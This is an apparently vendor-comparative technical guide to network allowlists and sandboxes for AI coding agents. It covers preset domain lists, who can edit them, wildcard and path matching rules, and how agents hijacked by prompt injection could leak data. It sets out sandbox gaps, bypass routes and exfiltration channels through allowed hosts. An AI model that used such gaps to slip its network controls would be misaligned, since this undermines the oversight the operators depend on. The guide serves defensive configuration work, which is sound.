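GitHub's firewall for Copilot applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, within the environment where GitHub runs it. It doesn't cover the setup commands that prepare this environment. It also doesn't cover MCP servers, which are external programs that offer tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. If an administrator connects an MCP server that fetches web pages, Copilot can use it to reach the web without the firewall checking the requests. GitHub itself supplies a browser through an MCP server, but by default that browser can open only pages hosted inside Copilot's own environment.

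Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Its fetch tool and MCP servers follow permission rules instead, so adding a domain to the sandbox's allowlist doesn't necessarily let the fetch tool open it. When Claude controls the user's screen, it works on the real desktop without a sandbox, but needs permission for each application.

Some shell commands also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Users can list programs that should always run outside it, and Claude may ask to rerun a failed command without it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. Codex on macOS is stricter by default and refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy.

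Codex has similar gaps in scope. Its local permission profiles cover sandboxed commands, while app connectors, MCP servers, browser use and web search have their own controls. By default, web search returns results from OpenAI's stored index even when commands have no network access. In the cloud version, setup scripts run before the agent starts, with full internet access and any secrets the user has stored for the environment. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent takes over, but a malicious package installed by a setup script could run while it has access to both the secrets and the internet.

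Anthropic offers its sandbox as a separate package that can enclose the whole Claude Code process or a local MCP server, so that one allowlist covers their direct network connections. The sandbox can't restrict what a remote MCP server does after it receives a request, because that server opens its own connections from another machine.

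## How the list is written and who can change it

Vendors usually let customers choose among no internet access, a ready-made list of domains, that list with additions, and the whole internet. The person running the agent, a project's maintainers or a company's administrators may make this choice, and many products combine their lists. So whether a research agent can open a given page depends on what the vendor put in the ready-made list and who can add to it.

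### From no access to the whole internet

Codex has no internet access in cloud tasks by default. According to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, a user who turns access on can start with an empty list, a preset called Common dependencies, or every domain. Claude Code's cloud sessions default to the Trusted level, a preset of package registries and other developer sites, according to Anthropic's undated *Configure cloud environments*.

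The table compares these choices with those for GitHub's Copilot and three other products. Kiro is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (documentation dated 2 October 2026). Docker's *Policies* covers Docker's sandboxes, and GitHub's *Network Permissions* covers Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents automatically in a code repository. Neither page is dated.

| Product | Least access | Preset | Own additions | Most access |
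|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud tasks | Off | Common dependencies | To the preset or to an empty list | All (unrestricted) |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | None | Trusted | Custom, with or without the preset | Full |
| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, recommended list off | Recommended allowlist | Custom allowlist | Firewall off |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | `network: {}` | `defaults` and other named groups | Domains listed beside the groups | Firewall off (deprecated) |
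| Kiro Web | Connections access only | Common dependencies | Custom allow-list | Open internet |
| Docker sandboxes | Locked Down | Balanced | Extra rules | Open |

The lowest network access setting differs between products. Docker's Locked Down policy blocks even the model provider's API, so an agent that depends on a cloud model can't work until someone adds that host. At Claude Code's None level, the agent can still reach Anthropic's API, work with GitHub through a separate proxy and use any MCP connectors the user has enabled. It can also read bug reports on GitHub, so text written by strangers can still reach it. Kiro's lowest level likewise lets the agent copy repositories from GitHub and GitLab and propose changes to them.

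### What the presets contain

Kiro's preset has the same name as Codex's and contains all 71 of its entries, plus `amazonaws.com` and `aws.amazon.com`.

Claude Code's Trusted list has 202 entries, but many are hostnames that share a domain, such as `api.github.com` and `gist.github.com`. The list covers 84 registered domains and the Codex preset covers 67, with 59 in both. Most of the eight that only Codex includes belong to Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora. Anthropic's list probably leaves them out because its cloud machines run Ubuntu. The 25 that only Anthropic includes are mostly its own sites, cloud services, and monitoring services such as Datadog and Sentry, which receive logs and error reports from programs.

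Neither the Codex preset nor the Trusted list includes journals, preprint servers, encyclopedias or government sites, so an agent confined to either can't open `arxiv.org`, `wikipedia.org` or any `.gov` address. Codex's preset includes `google.com`, so an agent using it may be able to load Google results, but the firewall would block most of the pages they link to. Some research material happens to be reachable because many researchers put their code and data on GitHub.

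GitHub's documentation describes Copilot's recommended allowlist by category. The list includes package repositories for common operating systems, container registries (which store packaged programs), package registries for 12 programming languages, and hosts for downloading web browsers for the agent to use in tests. It also includes certificate authorities, which programs contact to check that a site's certificate is still valid. GitHub's *Copilot allowlist reference* lists the individual hosts, such as `ocsp.globalsign.com` for the authority GlobalSign. None of the categories covers research or government sites.

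In Agentic Workflows, someone writing a workflow can name a group instead of listing hosts. For example, `python` covers the sites from which Python programmers download packages. GitHub offers 18 such groups: one for basic infrastructure, 12 for programming languages and five for other developer tools and services. Someone writing a workflow for legal or medical research would have to list every site individually.

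The same setting affects links in text. GitHub replaces an address with "(redacted)" if its domain isn't on the workflow's list, because a link can also carry data out. An agent might therefore correctly summarize a regulation it read about on an allowed site, but have its link to the regulator's own page redacted.

Docker's Balanced policy covers model providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. Docker doesn't list the individual hosts on the page describing the policy, but users can see the active rules by running `sbx policy ls`.

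Presets can also change without the customer doing anything. OpenAI promises to update its list in response to feedback and as developers' tools change. An administrator who wants to know exactly what the agent can reach would do better to copy the entries into a custom list, but would then have to maintain it.

### Who may edit the list

In July 2025, GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced new repository settings for Copilot's firewall, which let users add hosts, drop the recommended list or disable the firewall. Organisations got their own controls in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). An organisation can turn the firewall and the recommended list on or off for all its repositories, or leave each decision to them.

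An organisation can keep a list that applies to all its repositories. Repository administrators can't delete entries from that list, but they can add their own unless the organisation forbids it. By default, the organisation leaves all of these decisions to its repositories, so any repository administrator can switch the firewall off unless the organisation's owners change the settings.

On a developer's own machine, Claude Code reads settings from four places, according to Anthropic's settings page of June 2026. A company's IT department deploys managed settings, which users can't override. User settings apply to one developer in every project. Project settings are stored in the repository and affect everyone who works on it, while local settings affect one developer in one project.

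When two of these places give different values for a simple on-or-off setting, the managed value wins. Claude Code treats domain lists differently and merges them. If $A_i$ is the set of domains that place $i$ allows and $D_i$ the set it denies, sandboxed commands can reach, without further approval,

$$\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big)\setminus\Big(\bigcup_i D_i\Big).$$

Suppose the company allows `pypi.org`, the project adds `docs.example.com`, and the developer adds `news.example` but denies `pypi.org`. Commands can then reach `docs.example.com` and `news.example`, but not `pypi.org`. The company can prevent such additions with the `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting, which makes Claude Code ignore every allowed domain that doesn't come from managed settings. Claude Code still applies everyone's deny entries, so the commands in this example couldn't reach any domain.

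The agent may still be able to reach hosts that aren't on the merged list. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation of October 2026, Claude Code can ask the user whether to allow an unlisted host, and if the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the host for future sessions. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, it allows unlisted hosts without asking. Unlisted hosts are blocked in every mode only if the `allowManagedDomainsOnly` or `strictAllowlist` setting is on.

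Project settings create a further problem, because a developer who downloads a stranger's repository also downloads its settings. Since version 2.1.285, a company can require the sandbox and have Claude Code ignore repository settings that loosen it. Those presumably include extra domains, since under that setup Claude Code also stores newly approved hosts in the developer's user settings instead of the project's folder. But the fetch tool still follows the repository's permission rules. Before that version, any settings file could also send sandboxed traffic through a different proxy on the same machine, where Claude Code's domain lists don't apply.

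Companies have less control over Claude Code's cloud sessions. Anthropic lets administrators create shared environments, each with its own allowlist, but these appear alongside the personal environments that members create. Administrators can't apply one allowlist to every member's environments, so a member can bypass a strict shared list by using a personal environment with a looser one.

If an organisation manages its Docker policies centrally, Docker ignores a user's own rules unless the administrator has delegated that type of rule. Among the rules that apply, a deny rule overrides an allow rule, even a more specific one. A user who has denied `*.example.com` can't make an exception by allowing `docs.example.com` without first removing the deny rule. Blocked domains also take precedence in Agentic Workflows, where an author can block a whole group of domains at once. In E2B, allow entries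 take precedence, so a user could make that exception but couldn't use a deny entry to block part of what a broad allow rule permits.

In Claude Desktop, users can tighten the restrictions on web tools for themselves but not loosen them, according to Anthropic's December documentation. They can block a tool or require Claude to ask before each use. But plugins can widen access. If a plugin adds a command-line tool to the Cowork sandbox, the tool can reach any host the plugin declares, even one the administrator hasn't listed. A company that wants to control the list therefore also has to manage which plugins its staff install.

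### OpenAI's policy for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes how OpenAI restricts Codex internally. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample configuration allows `login.microsoftonline.com` and `*.openai.com`, and denies `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. The deny entry prevents anyone from approving a request to Pastebin in the middle of a task. It would be redundant if Codex refused every unlisted domain.

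The sample list, which may be incomplete, is far shorter than the preset OpenAI offers its customers. OpenAI doesn't rely on the domain list for everything its engineers need. For instance, a separate rule lets Codex view and list GitHub pull requests by running commands outside the sandbox without approval. The policy allows web searches only in cached mode.

Users can't override these requirements, but OpenAI tests different configurations for different teams. It also uses its logs to see how often the network rules block a request or require approval, and where the rules still need adjustment.

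### Unset lists and empty lists

A list with no entries can mean that an administrator decided to allow nothing or that nobody has made a decision yet. Claude Desktop's configuration window distinguishes between the two by showing an empty list as "Allow none" and an unset one as "Not set". Removing the last host from a list leaves it at "Allow none".

The effect depends on the type of session. The rules below are Anthropic's as of December 2026 and apply to a company that hasn't routed fetches through its own server.

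| State of the list | Fetches in Cowork and Chat | Fetches in Code sessions | Sandboxed shell commands in Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not set | The app refuses all of them | The list blocks nothing | No host, if the configuration comes from a managed source. With only a local configuration file, usually any host, because the unset list doesn't turn the sandbox on. |
| Empty | The app refuses all of them | The list blocks nothing | No host |
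| Only `docs.example.com` | Only that host | The list pre-approves that host but doesn't block others | Only that host |

In a Code session, the empty list would not have stopped Claude from opening the regulator's page in the earlier example. New Code sessions start in Auto mode, in which Claude Code fetches from unlisted hosts without asking. To prevent this, an administrator has to require approval for every fetch or remove the fetch tool, because no entry in the list can prevent it.

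The unset list is the more dangerous case for shell commands. A company might copy a configuration file to its laptops with a script and leave the list unset, expecting this to block everything. Anthropic treats the copied file as a local one, even if the company also enrols the laptops in a device management system. Unless another setting restricts them, shell commands in Code sessions can reach any host that the company's network allows. An explicit empty list would turn the sandbox on with no host allowed, but the laptop's user could edit the file. To lock the setting, the company has to deliver the configuration through a managed source.

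Other products treat a missing list differently. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub applies the `defaults` group if the workflow's author leaves out the network setting, and blocks all access if the author writes `network: {}`. In Claude Code, the treatment depends on the setting. The sandbox starts with an empty list of domains and may prompt the user about each new one. For MCP servers, according to Anthropic's June documentation, an undefined list of permitted servers means no restriction, and an empty list blocks them all.

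Setting the list explicitly is safer than relying on the default. A quick test is to have the agent open a harmless unlisted site twice, once with the fetch tool and once with `curl` in the shell. The two attempts may have different results, as the table shows.

### Questions to ask before adding a domain

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) suggests ways to assess a domain. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in making the problem look serious, but documents from the companies that make the agents support several of its points. An administrator could ask these questions about each candidate:

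- **Can strangers publish there?** Docker warns that allowing `github.com` gives access to everything on it, including content that users have posted. The bug report with hidden instructions was one example.
- **Does it accept uploads?** PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, a registry for JavaScript code, so a hijacked agent could publish a secret there. An attacker can also put their own access key in the hidden instructions, in which case the agent doesn't need an account.
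- **Do many customers share the domain?** Anyone can rent storage under `amazonaws.com`, so the rule `*.amazonaws.com` also admits an attacker's storage. Anthropic gives a similar warning about cloud providers' API addresses, through which a command could send data to an account outside the company.
- **Does it redirect elsewhere?** Links at `doi.org`, for example, lead to publishers' sites, so if the product checks redirects, adding `doi.org` alone would rarely get the agent to an article.
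- **Who runs it?** PromptArmor would exclude personal websites whose owners have no long record of good conduct, if the agent handles sensitive data. A research agent would lose many scholars' home pages under that rule, which seems a high price if the agent has no private data to leak.

PromptArmor's Google Forms example, in which an agent leaks data by opening a link with the answers already filled in, is less convincing than some of its others. The type of link PromptArmor shows normally just displays the form, so an attacker would probably need a different address that also submits it. The broader concern about allowing all of `docs.google.com` is still reasonable.

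For shared domains, an exact hostname is often enough. GitHub's reference lists `github-cloud.s3.amazonaws.com`, which is one storage area. But an exact hostname isn't enough for `storage.googleapis.com`, where many customers can keep files that are distinguished only by their paths.

The presets include many domains that do badly on these questions. `github.com` and `npmjs.com` are on both the Codex and the Claude Code lists, and the Trusted list also has `*.amazonaws.com` and hosts that receive logs for Datadog's customers. Vendors included these sites because programmers need them, not because they can't be used to leak data. Neither preset includes a national statistics office, whose site would usually do much better because only staff publish there and visitors can't normally upload anything.

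After choosing the first entries, an administrator can refine the list by trial and error, as OpenAI expects. Docker's `sbx policy log` command shows each blocked host, when the sandbox last tried to reach it and how many times it tried. The administrator can check these hosts against the questions above and add the ones that pass. This works well for software projects, which tend to contact the same registries every week. It works less well for research agents, because a new question may lead to sites that the agent has never tried to open and that therefore aren't in the log.

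## How domain and wildcard rules match

The same allowlist entry can have different effects in different products, so an administrator has to write it the way each product expects. On a Claude API allowlist, `example.com` lets the fetch tool open pages on `docs.example.com`, but in Docker's sandboxes the same entry leaves `docs.example.com` blocked. Both products accept the entry, so the administrator may not notice the difference until the agent tries to open a page.

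### Labels and subdomains

A hostname is a series of labels separated by dots, so `a.b.example.com` has four labels. The most general label comes last, and the owner of `example.com` controls every hostname that ends in those two labels. A correct rule therefore compares whole labels, starting from the right.

Number the labels from the right, so that a hostname has the labels $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and the domain in a rule, leaving out any asterisks, has the labels $r_1,\dots,r_m$. The hostname belongs to that domain if

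$$m\le n\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_i=r_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

A hostname with $n$ labels that belongs to a domain with $m$ labels has $k=n-m$ extra labels on the left. For the domain `example.com`, $k$ is 0 for `example.com` itself, 1 for `www.example.com` and 2 for `a.b.example.com`. The hostname `notexample.com` doesn't belong to the domain, because its second label from the right is `notexample`.

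Products differ mainly in which values of $k$ a rule accepts:

- An exact rule accepts only $k=0$, the domain itself.
- A one-label wildcard accepts only $k=1$.
- An any-depth wildcard accepts $k\ge 1$, which means every subdomain but not the domain itself.
- A whole-domain rule accepts $k\ge 0$.

### Entries without an asterisk

On the Claude API, a bare entry such as `example.com` covers the domain and its subdomains, according to Anthropic (23 November 2026). The entry `docs.example.com` does not cover `example.com` or `api.example.com`. Bare entries also cover subdomains in GitHub's Copilot (16 April 2026) and Agentic Workflows (1 May 2026).

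One of GitHub's examples for Agentic Workflows wrongly lists `raw.githubusercontent.com` among the hosts that the entry `github.com` allows. That host is a subdomain of `githubusercontent.com`, not `github.com`, so the agent can reach it only if another entry covers it.

Cisco Umbrella is a service that companies use to filter their staff's web traffic, so it may check an agent's requests at the company's perimeter. Umbrella's *Wildcards and Destination Lists* (copy of September 2025) explains that every entry has an implied wildcard on both sides, so `domain.com` covers all its subdomains and paths.

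A bare entry matches only the exact host in Claude Code's fetch permissions (Anthropic, 31 October 2026), Codex (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*, 7 June 2026) and Docker's sandboxes (Docker, May 2026). Anthropic's documentation for Claude Desktop has no explicit rule for bare entries. They probably match exactly there too, because in Code sessions the app turns each listed host into a Claude Code fetch rule.

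Under an exact rule, `example.com` and `www.example.com` need separate entries, even though most people think of them as one site. If `example.com` redirects to `www.example.com` and only `example.com` is on the allowlist, the agent gets the redirect but can't follow it.

An allow entry that matches too little blocks pages the agent needs, but exact rules are riskier in a deny list because they can leave a site open. A Claude Code rule that denies fetches from `example.com` doesn't cover `www.example.com`, whereas the same entry in the Claude API's list of blocked domains covers the whole site. Someone who moves a list from one product to another therefore needs to check the deny entries especially carefully.

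### Entries with asterisks

In Claude Code and Claude Desktop, `*.example.com` matches subdomains at any depth, such as `www.example.com` and `a.b.example.com`, but not `example.com` itself. Covering a whole site therefore takes two entries, the bare domain and the wildcard. Docker also advises listing both for its sandboxes, but its own example for package managers allows `*.pypi.org` without `pypi.org`, the host that Python's installer contacts by default. If an administrator started from the Locked Down policy and copied the example, Python packages would still fail to install.

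GitHub's Agentic Workflows match `*.example.com` to the whole domain, just as they do `example.com`. The Claude API doesn't allow an asterisk in the domain and returns a 400 (invalid request) error. Cisco Umbrella doesn't support asterisks either.

TLS certificates, which prove a site's identity to a browser, give the same notation yet another meaning. Under RFC 9525, the internet standard for checking names in certificates, an asterisk stands for exactly one label. A certificate for `*.example.com` is valid for `www.example.com` but not for `example.com` or `a.b.example.com`. An administrator used to certificate wildcards might expect an allowlist entry to cover only one label, but in Claude Desktop it would admit many more hosts.

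According to OpenAI, `**.example.com` in Codex matches the apex and its subdomains, while `*.example.com` matches only subdomains. OpenAI doesn't specify how many levels of subdomain the single asterisk matches. In a personal blog post, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, Vaughan (2026) says it matches only direct subdomains, so `a.b.example.com` would need the double asterisk.

Docker's *sbx policy allow network* (14 November 2026) likewise lists single-label and multi-label wildcards as separate forms, but it describes `*.npmjs.org` as allowing all subdomains. In both products, an administrator who needs a host more than one label below the domain should test the wildcard or list the host by exact name.

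Sources also disagree about a lone asterisk in Codex. Vaughan's sample company policy allows two hosts and denies `*`, which he says blocks everything else. According to OpenAI's documentation, a lone asterisk is valid only in an allow rule, where it matches any public host that no other rule denies. OpenAI's account is the one to follow, and it fits better with Codex's other rules. Deny rules always override allow rules, so denying `*` would block the two allowed hosts too. The rule would also be unnecessary, because the proxy blocks every external host that no rule allows.

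In Claude Code, `WebFetch` and `WebFetch(domain:*)` both permit fetches from every domain, but `WebFetch(domain:*)` also adds every domain to the sandbox's list, which opens the shell's network access. `WebFetch` alone leaves that list unchanged, so it is the better choice for a user who wants a research agent to read widely without giving its shell the same freedom. Docker uses `**` to match every host, and Agentic Workflows don't accept a lone `*` in strict mode.

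Some products allow an asterisk elsewhere in the domain. In Claude Code, `example.*` matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, because an asterisk in that position can't cross a dot. Anthropic says this keeps a trailing wildcard from matching domains that an attacker could register, but it only partly does, because an attacker could still register `example` under any ending where the name is available. Docker also accepts a question mark for any single character and brackets for a choice of characters, so `api[12].example.com` matches `api1.example.com` and `api2.example.com`. These forms are safer because all the matching names still belong to the owner of `example.com`.

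### The rules compared

The table shows which addresses each rule matches. The first four address columns are home pages, and the last is a blog post on the apex domain. An allowlist match permits the request only if no deny rule also applies.

| Rule | Where it applies | `example.com` | `www.example.com` | `a.b.example.com` | `notexample.com` | `example.com/blog/post-1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
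| `example.com` | Claude API, Copilot, Agentic Workflows, Cisco Umbrella | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `example.com` | Claude Code fetches, Codex, Docker | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| `example.com` | Claude Desktop | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
| `*.example.com` | Agentic Workflows | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `*.example.com` | Claude Code fetches, Claude Desktop | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
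| `*.example.com` | Codex, Docker | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| `*.example.com` | TLS certificates | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| `*.example.com` | Claude API, Cisco Umbrella | Not valid | Not valid | Not valid | Not valid | Not valid |
| `**.example.com` | Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `**.example.com` | Docker | Unclear | Probably | Yes | No | Unclear |
| `example.com/blog` | Claude API search | No | No | No | No | Yes |
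| `example.com/blog` | Claude API fetch | No | No | No | No | No |
| `https://example.com/blog/` | Copilot | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Rules with a path

A path rule is useful when an administrator trusts one part of a site but not the rest. For HTTPS, only the tool or a proxy that decrypts traffic can enforce it.

Anthropic's fetch tool never matches entries with a path, although it could presumably check paths. Anthropic's older documentation listed `example.com/blog` as a supported entry, and that text still appeared in a copy of the tool's page stored on 23 June 2026. The text was already out of date, because a copy stored on 7 June covers newer models and replaces the rules with a link to another page. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the tool changed or the old page was wrong. Either way, a developer who followed the old page may now have an allowlist that blocks the blog it was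 supposed to allow.

The entry `example.com/*` is valid and seems to cover the whole site, but the asterisk is in the path, so the entry presumably never matches a fetch. The mistake is worse in a blocklist. Blocking `example.com/private` would remove those pages from search results, but Claude could still fetch them if it had their URLs.

In Copilot, an administrator can enter either a domain or a full URL. According to GitHub, the entry `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` allows that page and everything below it, such as `/project-1/tags/latest`. It doesn't allow other projects, other hosts or unencrypted requests. The bare domain `packages.contoso.corp` would also allow `prod.packages.contoso.corp`. An administrator who pastes an address from a browser may therefore create a much narrower rule than intended. Entries in the Claude API should omit the scheme (`https://`), while in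 Agentic Workflows that run Copilot, including it restricts a domain to encrypted requests.

To use path rules in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a workflow author has to turn on TLS inspection and list the permitted URLs separately, for example `https://github.com/githubnext/*`. One of GitHub's samples has a similar entry and also lists `github.com` as an allowed domain. GitHub doesn't explain how the two entries combine, so it is worth testing whether the rest of the site stays blocked.

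Docker's path rules are case-insensitive, so `/API/**` also matches `/api/items`. Many web servers treat paths as case-sensitive, so a rule could allow pages that the administrator didn't mean to include. Docker's rules can also require a particular value in the query. Its cloud sandboxes accept only host rules, not path or query rules.

Blaxel, another sandbox vendor, simplifies a request's path before comparing it with a rule. In a path, two dots mean "go up one level", so `/company-mercor/../other/obj` leads to `/other/obj`. A simple text comparison would allow this request because the original path begins with `/company-mercor`. Blaxel refuses the request because it checks the simplified path.

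Blaxel's sample rule, `/company-mercor*` on the host `storage.googleapis.com`, also matches `/company-mercor-1/obj`. The first part of a path on that host usually names one customer's storage area, and another customer could choose a name that begins the same way. Putting a slash before the wildcard would avoid this. Blaxel also ignores the query string when matching, so a request to a permitted path could still carry data out in the query string.

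Blaxel treats an incorrectly formatted pattern as a plain domain that matches no additional domains. Blaxel describes this as failing safely, which is true for an allowlist. In its list of forbidden domains, the same mistake could allow access to a page that the administrator meant to block.

### Errors from comparing text

Some programs compare addresses as plain text instead of label by label. The table shows the results of four tests for whether a hostname belongs to `example.com`. Only the last test is correct.

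| Test | `www.example.com` | `notexample.com` | `example.com.attacker.example` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with `example.com` | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Ends with `example.com` | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Contains `example.com` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Is `example.com`, or ends with `.example.com` | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

The first test is unsafe because a hostname's last labels determine who controls it. Whoever owns `attacker.example` can put any labels in front of it, including a trusted name. The second test is unsafe because it can match part of a label, so anyone who registers `notexample.com` can pass. The dot at the start of `.example.com` in the last test forces the match to begin at a label boundary.

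NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, a February 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the fetch tool in early versions of Claude Code checked only whether an address began with a trusted domain. An attacker could have registered a domain that passed this check, and Claude Code could then have contacted it without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the problem in version 1.0.111. The flaw was in the check, so an administrator would not have found it by reviewing the list of trusted domains.

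Rules that match the text of shell commands are even less reliable. In Anthropic's example, a rule meant to limit `curl` to `http://github.com/` doesn't match a GitHub request if Claude puts an option before the address, uses `https` or stores the address in a variable. A short link that redirects to GitHub doesn't match either. Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs, and allowing `github.com` in the fetch tool instead. It also recommends a sandbox allowlist if the restriction has to hold, because Claude could start the same program in a way that the deny rule doesn't match.

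### A correct matching procedure

A program that enforces an allowlist can avoid these errors by checking each request as follows.

1. **Parse the address.** Separate it into scheme, hostname, port, path and query with the same parser that the client will use. In `https://example.com@attacker.example/`, the hostname is `attacker.example`, because the text before the @ sign is a user name. If the checker and the client read an address differently, the checker may approve one host while the client contacts another.
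2. **Normalise the hostname.** Change capital letters to small ones, remove a dot at the end and convert any non-English letters to the standard ASCII form that the domain name system uses. Claude Code, for example, treats `example.com.` and `example.com` as the same host.
3. **Handle IP addresses separately.** The numbers in `192.0.2.1` aren't labels, so a domain wildcard should never match them. Codex requires an exact entry for an address on the local machine or a private network, and OpenAI specifies that a wildcard doesn't count.
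4. **Compare whole labels from the right.** If they all match, check whether the number of extra labels is one that the rule accepts.
5. **Check the rest of the rule.** If it includes a scheme, port, method or path, compare those too, after simplifying the path.
6. **Apply deny rules first.** Refuse the request if any deny rule matches. Otherwise, permit it if an allow rule matches, and refuse it if none does.
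7. **Repeat for every redirect.** Don't let the client follow a redirect automatically. Start again at step 1 with the new address before sending anything to it.

For example, a policy might allow `example.com` and deny `private.example.com`, with each rule including subdomains. An agent requests `https://Docs.Example.COM./guides/install`, and the program normalises the hostname to `docs.example.com`. Only the allow rule matches, because the deny rule requires `private` as the third label from the right, so the program sends the request. The server then redirects to `files.private.example.com`. Both rules match this hostname, but the deny rule overrides the allow rule, so the program doesn't follow the redirect.

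Step 6 varies by product. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require the user's approval, and then allow rules. As in Docker, a specific allow rule can't override a broader deny rule, so an administrator who wants to allow only one subdomain has to deny the others one by one.

Claude Desktop performs step 7 for its own fetches. If a company routes fetches through its own server, that server follows the redirects, and Claude Code can't detect where they lead. According to Anthropic (2 December 2026), if a deny or approval rule names any site, every fetch through such a server fails unless the server reports the page's final address. By the time it reports the address, the server has presumably already contacted the site, so the rule can keep the page from the model but can't stop the request.

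### Lookalike letters

Domain names can contain letters from many alphabets, and some of these look identical on a screen, such as the Cyrillic а and the Latin a. Anthropic's older fetch page warned that `аmazon.com` with a Cyrillic first letter is a different domain from `amazon.com`, and that such names could bypass domain filters.

The domain name system stores names in ASCII, a basic set of English letters, digits and symbols. Software converts names with other letters into a code that begins with `xn--`, so `amazon.com` spelled with a Cyrillic first letter becomes `xn--mazon-3ve.com`. A program that follows step 2 compares this code with `amazon.com` and finds no match, so lookalikes shouldn't get past an allowlist that contains the correct name.

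The larger danger is that a person mistakes a lookalike domain for the real one. An administrator may copy the lookalike into the allowlist, or a user may approve it when the agent asks for permission. A blocklist is easier to evade than an allowlist, because blocking `amazon.com` doesn't block its lookalikes.

The checker and the client can also end up with different hostnames. Some characters, such as the wide Latin letters in East Asian fonts, turn into ordinary letters when software normalises a name, and the client may normalise them when the checker doesn't. Anthropic notes that parsers may differ in this way, and recommends testing filters with lookalike names and regularly searching the allowlist for suspicious characters.

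Anthropic also recommends using only ASCII names where possible. This makes entries easier to check, but it excludes some genuine sites whose names contain other letters, unless the administrator enters the `xn--` form. ASCII names can also look alike, as with `exarnple.com`, where the r and n together resemble an m. Spelling mistakes are easy to miss too. GitHub's Copilot documentation has a sample address with `consoto` instead of `contoso` in a list of addresses that its rule would block. The firewall would block that address because of the misspelled host, not the path that the example is supposed to illustrate.

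### Domains with many owners

Comparing labels shows whether two hostnames share an ending, but not whether they have the same owner. Anyone can register a name under `com`, so `*.com` would admit millions of unrelated sites. The same is true of `co.uk`, even though it has two labels like `example.com`, so counting labels can't show which part of a hostname somebody has registered.

The Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain with Mozilla's support, solves much of this problem. It lists the domain endings, called public suffixes, under which different people can get their own names. Browsers use it to prevent one site from setting cookies for all the others under the same ending. A public suffix plus one more label is a registrable domain, which normally has a single owner.

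| Hostname | Public suffix | Registrable domain |
|---|---|---|
| `docs.example.com` | `com` | `example.com` |
| `www.example.co.uk` | `co.uk` | `example.co.uk` |
| `alice.github.io` | `github.io` | `alice.github.io` |
| `data.s3.amazonaws.com` | `s3.amazonaws.com` | `data.s3.amazonaws.com` |

The last two suffixes belong to companies that let their customers use subdomains. GitHub users can publish websites under `github.io`, so a rule for `alice.github.io` admits Alice's site, while `*.github.io` admits every user's site, including any that an attacker creates. In products where a bare entry also covers subdomains, `github.io` has the same effect as `*.github.io`.

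A product could use the list to refuse or flag such rules. A proposal on W3C's site does this for a browser feature that lets web developers turn on certain capabilities for other sites. It permits wildcards because some content delivery networks spread their material over hundreds of subdomains, but it requires at least a registrable domain after the asterisk, so `https://*.bar.foo.com/` is valid and `https://*.com/` is not. Cisco Umbrella accepts an entry such as `com`, but warns that allowing a whole ending may expose the network to malware and that blocking one may block more than expected, because many sites depend on other domains.

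The W3C proposal's test would still accept `*.amazonaws.com`, because `amazonaws.com` is a registrable domain. The public suffixes that Amazon's customers use, such as `s3.amazonaws.com`, are subdomains of it. A careful checker would therefore also look for public suffixes below the rule's domain. This would still miss some shared domains, since many company suffixes are on the list only because their owners asked. The list also can't distinguish customers who share a hostname but have different paths, as on `storage.googleapis.com`.

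A wildcard on a public suffix is sometimes reasonable. Sites under the public suffix `gov.uk` have many different owners, but only public bodies can register names there, so an administrator might choose `*.gov.uk` to let a research agent read British government sites without listing each department.

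## What an allowlist stops and what it lets through

Careful matching limits an agent to the hosts that its administrator meant to allow. Whether this keeps private data from leaking depends on what those hosts do with the data they receive and whether the agent has other ways to send it. The paper *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues strongly for allowlists, using the example of an agent that takes customer records from a company's database and updates Salesforce, an online service for managing sales. According to the paper, if the agent can contact only those two systems, injected instructions can't make it send data to anyone else's server.

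### The argument in three premises

The reasoning behind this claim has three premises:

1. To steal data through a hijacked agent, an attacker needs a host whose incoming data he can read.
2. No host on the allowlist is such a host.
3. Everything the agent sends out passes through the filter.

If all three are true, the attacker can't get the data. Let $R$ be the set of hosts whose incoming data the attacker can read. In terms of the total reach defined earlier, the data stays in as long as

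$$\text{total reach}\cap R=\varnothing.$$

The administrator can restrict the agent's reach but has little influence over $R$. An attacker can add to $R$ by opening an account on a service, buying a domain or breaking into a server. A safe allowlist can therefore become unsafe even if nobody edits it.

The claim that an attacker needs a host he can read is nearly true by definition if reading includes observing indirect signs. For instance, some sites publish a file's download count, so outsiders can see the number change even though they can't see the individual requests. Such channels carry very little data, but a password is short enough that they could leak one.

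### Allowed hosts that an attacker can read

The weakest premise is that an attacker can't read data sent to any of the allowed hosts. Anthropic (June 2026) warns customers that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create a path for exfiltration. Docker (March 2026) gives a similar warning with the same example and advises customers to "only allow domains you trust with your data", which is a stricter test than whether a site is reputable. GitHub is reputable, but its users can publish there, so an attacker may be able to read what a hijacked agent posts. Docker's example of a policy for package managers only, on the same page as its warning, allows `github.com`.

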